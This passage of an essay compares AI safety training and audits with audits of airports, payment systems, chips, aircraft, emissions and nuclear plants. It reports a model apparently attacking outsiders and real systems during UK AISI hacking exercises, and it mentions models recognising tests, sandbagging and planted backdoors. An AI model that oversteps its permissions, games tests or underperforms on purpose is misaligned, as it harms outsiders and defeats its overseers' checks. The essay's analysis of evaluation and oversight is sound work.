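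Anthropic also searched its past records for incidents like the four it already knew about, in which models had reached real systems during hacking exercises. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents and no others as serious. This is useful evidence about outcomes, but a search that catches only about half of such cases could still have found all four. The reviewer was also a Claude model, so it may have accepted the same bad arguments as the models it was checking.

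Bot Mutiny, citing Anthropic, reports that UK AISI has since decided to run these hacking tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. It is also introducing checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

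## What the cases share, and how far they apply to AI

In each of these cases a system passed a check and then turned out to have the kind of fault that the check should have excluded:

| Case | What the checkers examined | Who checked, and who paid | What they missed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport checkpoints | Whether screeners followed procedures | The TSA, with public money | Most of the mock weapons that testers carried | Covert tests |
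| Target | The network that handled card data | Trustwave, paid by Target | A way in through a contractor's login | A call from the Justice Department |
| Infineon's chips | Design, development and resistance to attack | Licensed laboratories, paid by vendors | Predictable primes and a timing leak | Outside researchers |
| Nimrod XV230 | A written safety argument | QinetiQ and the MOD, paid by the MOD | Fuel that could reach a hot duct | A fatal fire |
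| Boeing 737 MAX | Compliance with airworthiness standards | The FAA, and Boeing's own staff on its behalf | One faulty sensor could keep pushing the nose down | Two crashes |
| Delve's customers | Security controls | Audit firms, paid by the customers | Allegedly, whether the controls worked at all | A leaked spreadsheet |
| LiteLLM's second report | Security controls | A new auditor, paid by LiteLLM | An exposed master key that still worked | A second attack |
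| Gujarat's factories | Pollution | Auditors, paid by the factories | Most of the excessive readings | Repeat measurements by engineers |
| Volkswagen's diesels | Exhaust in a laboratory | American regulators | Far higher emissions on the road | Road tests by university researchers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Behaviour in tests before release | Mainly Anthropic, at its own expense | Readiness to attack outsiders | An exercise run by UK AISI |

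In most of these cases, the checker worked for somebody who wanted a pass. The faults all came to light through attacks, accidents, a leak, or tests by outsiders with no stake in the result, rather than through the next routine check. This pattern partly reflects which cases people write about.

### Six ways a pass can mislead

A pass may cover only one date or one part of the system. Target's assessor left out the contractor's portal, and LiteLLM loosened its rule for approving releases a few weeks after its new report. These limits apply at least as strongly to AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a whole company by one of its parts. A developer runs many versions of its models at once, including custom versions for large customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public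 product. Each model may also behave differently after the developer connects a new tool or relaxes a filter, so an auditor's conclusions can go out of date within days or weeks.

The checker may also be weak, like the scanning services that passed the faulty web shop, or depend on the company it is checking, like the auditors in Gujarat. AI developers do most of their testing themselves. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators in late 2025 had only the access that ordinary customers have, and developers could decide whether to give them more. A government body such as UK AISI does not need the developers' money, but it still needs their cooperation to test a model with its filters switched off.

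Sometimes nobody tests for the kind of flaw that is there. Apparently no laboratory looked for a pattern in Infineon's primes. Anthropic's tests before release likewise did not reveal how readily Mythos 5 would attack outsiders. This is probably a worse problem for language models than for chips, because a chip has a few functions and people use a language model for almost anything. (Infineon's timing leak doesn't fit this explanation, because laboratories do look for such leaks.)

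The requirement itself can be wrong, as the four-second assumption about Boeing's pilots was. AI developers face few detailed requirements so far, and there are no generally accepted criteria for auditing the most capable models. For now, the mistakes are mostly in developers' own rules, such as training that makes a model refuse harmless questions. If regulators make today's tests binding, AI developers could also have to meet requirements that are wrong, as happened in aviation.

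False evidence is the failure that applies least to AI so far. Gujarat's auditors apparently made up readings, and Delve's accuser alleges something similar, but none of the AI failures described above involved invented test results. Unlike a factory, though, a model might itself mislead its testers by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

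Finally, the system may recognise the test, as Volkswagen's cars, some airport screeners and several AI models did. This separates AI from most of the older cases. A payment server or a hot air duct behaves the same whether or not it is being audited, and most certification schemes are designed on that assumption.

### Where the comparison with safety training holds

In both fields, people describe a completed procedure as if it had achieved its intended result. A company with a SOC 2 report is called "SOC 2 certified". AI researchers speak of "alignment training", which names the training after the result they hope for. UK AISI's testers relied on that result when they did not instruct the models to leave real people alone.

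The developer also usually designs both the procedure and the check. Boeing wrote the requirements for MCAS and then analysed how it might fail, so both relied on the same mistaken view of the danger. An AI developer that has not thought of some kind of misbehaviour will probably leave it out of both the training and the tests, and a good score will not reveal the omission.

A penetration tester with more than 20 years' experience describes a related habit in *Security Mindset*, a post that applies lessons from software security to AI. Every year he reported the same flaw to one client, and every year the client blocked the exact attack he had used without correcting the mistake that made it possible. Each time, the client could truthfully have said it had dealt with the previous year's finding. A developer that trains its model against each new jailbreak similarly risks blocking known attacks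 while leaving the underlying flaw in place.

He still recommends keeping lists of known attacks, because enough examples may eventually reveal the underlying cause. He could find a lasting remedy for about 80% of the kinds of flaw found in web applications, often by removing the function that let programmers make the mistake. He doubts this would suit AI research. Li and Zhao attempt a remedy of this kind by proposing separate software that checks an agent's permissions.

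### Where it breaks down

Safety training changes a model, whereas an audit only observes a system, so completing safety training is more like fitting sprinklers in a building than passing a fire inspection. Safety training can be a good reason to worry less about a model, just as sprinklers are a good reason to worry less about fire. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the best method cut Llama's compliance with one set of harmful requests from 65.5% to 1.2%. Companies also repair things to pass audits, but an audit would not normally have such a large effect.

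Tests of a model are also cheap to repeat. If a model does something harmful in one run out of 1,000, then 3,000 independent runs have about a 95% chance of showing it at least once:

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95

An AI model can be put through the same test 3,000 times, whereas Boeing could not have flown 3,000 aircraft with faulty sensors to see how many crashed. But repeating a test helps only with harm that the test can provoke. If a model never misbehaves in a particular exercise, 3,000 runs will reveal no more than one. Similarly, a leak in Infineon's code went undetected through about 80 evaluations.

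The biggest advantage of studying AI is that researchers can compare a trained model with an untrained copy, so that the training is the only difference between them. Studies of certified workplaces could only compare them with similar uncertified ones. Researchers can also plant a bad behaviour in copies of a model, as Hubinger and colleagues did, and count how many copies pass the developer's safety tests. That would measure the probability that an unsafe model passes, although planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than ones that arise on their own.

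So safety training is a better reason for confidence than most certificates, if someone makes and publishes these measurements. When a model's weights are secret, usually only the developer can compare it with a copy that hasn't had the safety training. A customer who knows only that the training took place is in much the same position as one who sees a SOC 2 logo.

### Is safety a property of the model?

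Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that even perfect training and testing could not make a model safe, because safety depends on how people use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal tricks people into opening something harmful, often with an email that only mentions a deadline and asks the reader to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a model could not reliably refuse to write phishing emails unless it refused to write any emails at all.

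They find the same pattern elsewhere. Someone developing a biological weapon would mostly ask about ordinary biology. A propagandist could ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading part later. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

They therefore want the main defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. Whoever runs the model can also review all of a customer's requests, which together reveal more about the customer's intentions than any single request. They accept that training still matters for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also say the argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking than to misuse.

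Brundage and colleagues supply part of a reply to this essay, though they were not responding to it. Thousands of products may use the same model, so correcting a fault in the model protects all of them, whereas defences outside the model have to catch the fault separately in each product. UK AISI's simulations supply another part. In the same scenarios, some models never tried to attack outsiders while others did so in up to 60% of runs, and much of that gap evidently comes from the models' own dispositions. Mythos 5 went on attacking after researchers had added notes that the maintainer was a real person, so it did not lack the relevant context.

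Narayanan and Kapoor seem largely right about cases where a person uses a model's text to do harm. But they wrote before agents were common, and an agent can do the harm itself. An agent also usually sees more of the circumstances than a chatbot that only drafts an email, so its own dispositions matter more.

The system around the model matters in both cases, and researchers have neglected it. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI concerned the model and only 3% concerned the full system. They searched for work on auditing AI systems beyond the model and found 58 relevant documents among 4,259. About two-thirds of the 58 proposed or discussed an approach instead of applying an existing one.

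### Four levels of AI audit

Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors examine the leading AI companies as a whole, including models that only their own staff use, and state how much confidence each audit supports. They describe four levels. The costs are loose estimates:

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors could catch | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
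| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Careless practice; a company's selection of its most favourable results | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of cheating |

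They recommend level 1 for all leading developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Level 1 already exists, and they consider one of the first examples to be a review by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. In January 2026 they judged level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible with current technology.

A level 1 audit might have caught Mythos 5's behaviour before release, because the auditors can switch off filters and run their own tests. In UK AISI's exercise, the model took unsanctioned action against real targets in 21% of its runs. Ten similar runs, if independent, would have had about a 91% chance of showing it at least once. But the auditors would have needed to think of a similar exercise and make it convincing without putting real people at risk.

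At level 2, the auditors also interview staff, repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers receive. An audit of this kind would have suited the Nimrod, because its crews could have corrected much of the safety case if asked. At Boeing, it might have found the internal records of the test pilot's slow reaction and the outdated failure analysis of MCAS.

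Levels 3 and 4 are for companies that might deceive their auditors, as Volkswagen did. But the road tests that exposed Volkswagen needed no access to the company, so independent measurement under ordinary conditions can sometimes replace very deep access. Brundage and colleagues accept that even a level 4 audit, the most expensive kind, could miss an unknown weakness in cryptography that people have used for years, and the laboratories that examined Infineon's chips missed a similar one.

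They also want a certificate to lapse automatically when the company makes an important change to the model or its safeguards. Under that rule, LiteLLM's looser approval process would have triggered a review. But developers change their systems constantly, and nobody has settled how large a change must be to count.

The weakest part of the proposal is its rule on who pays the auditor. At level 3 someone other than the developer must pay, but at the first two levels the developer may pay as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The paper acknowledges that an auditor may still expect a favourable finding to bring more work, and calls for progress towards other payment arrangements by the end of 2026. Given the results of the Gujarat experiment, it seems a mistake to wait until level 3 to require independent payment. Paying auditors from a central fund and assigning them at random would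 need no new technology and would probably add little to the cost. The main obstacle is that few people have the skills to do the audits, and many of them have worked for the companies or own shares in them.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could carry out these audits. The same caution applies to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), for which more than 20 leaders and experts ranked ways of making AI more secure. They ranked audit protocols seventh for importance, and specifications for top-level tests by simulated attackers second for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests and audits.

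### Nuclear inspection after Three Mile Island

Most of these AI audits are still plans, but American nuclear inspectors have worked under a comparable reform for 26 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects the country's reactors, used to grade them A, B or C. Lochbaum (2016) reports in *Reactor Oversight Process* that Three Mile Island got Bs shortly before one of its reactors partly melted down in 1979, and points out that even a C meant "acceptable". Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the industry.

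The NRC first responded to the accident by replacing the letter ratings with the numbers 1 to 3, the worst of which still meant "acceptable". While it used those ratings, more than three dozen reactors had to stay shut for over a year to correct safety problems. The NRC made a bigger change in April 2000, when it began directing inspectors to the equipment and activities that contribute most to the risk of an accident.

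To decide what those are, engineers estimate how often a part will fail and how likely the failure is to damage the reactor core. As an invented example, suppose that one valve fails once in 100 years and has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage when it does. Another fails once in 10,000 years, but with a one-in-a-hundred chance:

first valve: 10^-2 × 10^-6 = 10^-8 per year

second valve: 10^-4 × 10^-2 = 10^-6 per year

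The second valve fails 100 times less often but contributes 100 times more risk, so inspectors should spend more time on it. An inspector who only counted broken rules would probably focus on the first valve.

The reform kept compliance mandatory. Under the NRC's 1995 policy on risk assessment, plants must still obey the existing rules until the NRC revises them. Critics of the old ratings mainly complained that they were subjective and inconsistent, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). Under the new system, each plant also reports figures every quarter, such as its number of unplanned shutdowns. Bad figures or serious inspection findings lead to more inspection and, at worst, to compulsory closure.

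Events that could have led to a serious accident have fallen by about 60% since 2000, and unplanned shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the first five years. But every plant came under the new system at once, so there is no comparison group, and the plants also improved their equipment over this period. Lochbaum, who considers the new system far superior, notes that long closures became much rarer and that this could also be a sign of weaker oversight.

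Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, shows how the approach can fail. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reports that workers found a pineapple-sized hole in the steel lid of its reactor vessel in March 2002. Leaking boric acid had eaten through the lid, probably over several years, leaving only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The NRC considered the owner a good performer, so it had inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. A few months earlier, it had also let the owner postpone a shutdown for crack inspections, partly on the basis of a risk estimate that was too low but still exceeded the level the NRC normally accepts.

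Risk-based inspection would probably have focused on the Nimrod's hot duct, since a fire there could destroy the aircraft. But the Nimrod team rated an explosion in the bay containing the duct "improbable", and inspectors who accepted that rating would have looked elsewhere.

The reform did not require much more inspection. In 2000 the standard programme took about 2,165 hours a year at each site, roughly one person's working year, and by early 2026 it took 2,012. In March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, with others already made or proposed, cut the hours by 38%, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC justifies the cut mainly by the industry's good record. That is reasonable for a whole industry with decades of data, but the NRC missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse partly because the plant had a good reputation.

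An AI regulator could require similar quarterly figures, such as how many times per million tasks a developer's agents exceed their permissions, and send in outside inspectors when the rate is high. The figures would come from real use, so a model's ability to recognise tests would matter less. However, developers would be counting their own failures, and their monitors miss some. Estimating the risk of rare disasters would also be much harder than for reactors, because reactors run for decades with largely the same equipment, while developers replace their leading models within months.

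The NRC also keeps at least two resident inspectors at every plant. The same arrangement at half a dozen leading AI developers would need only about 12 people. They would have to know which early signs of trouble matter. The inspectors at Davis-Besse had seen the boric acid deposits on the reactor lid but had not realised how serious they were.
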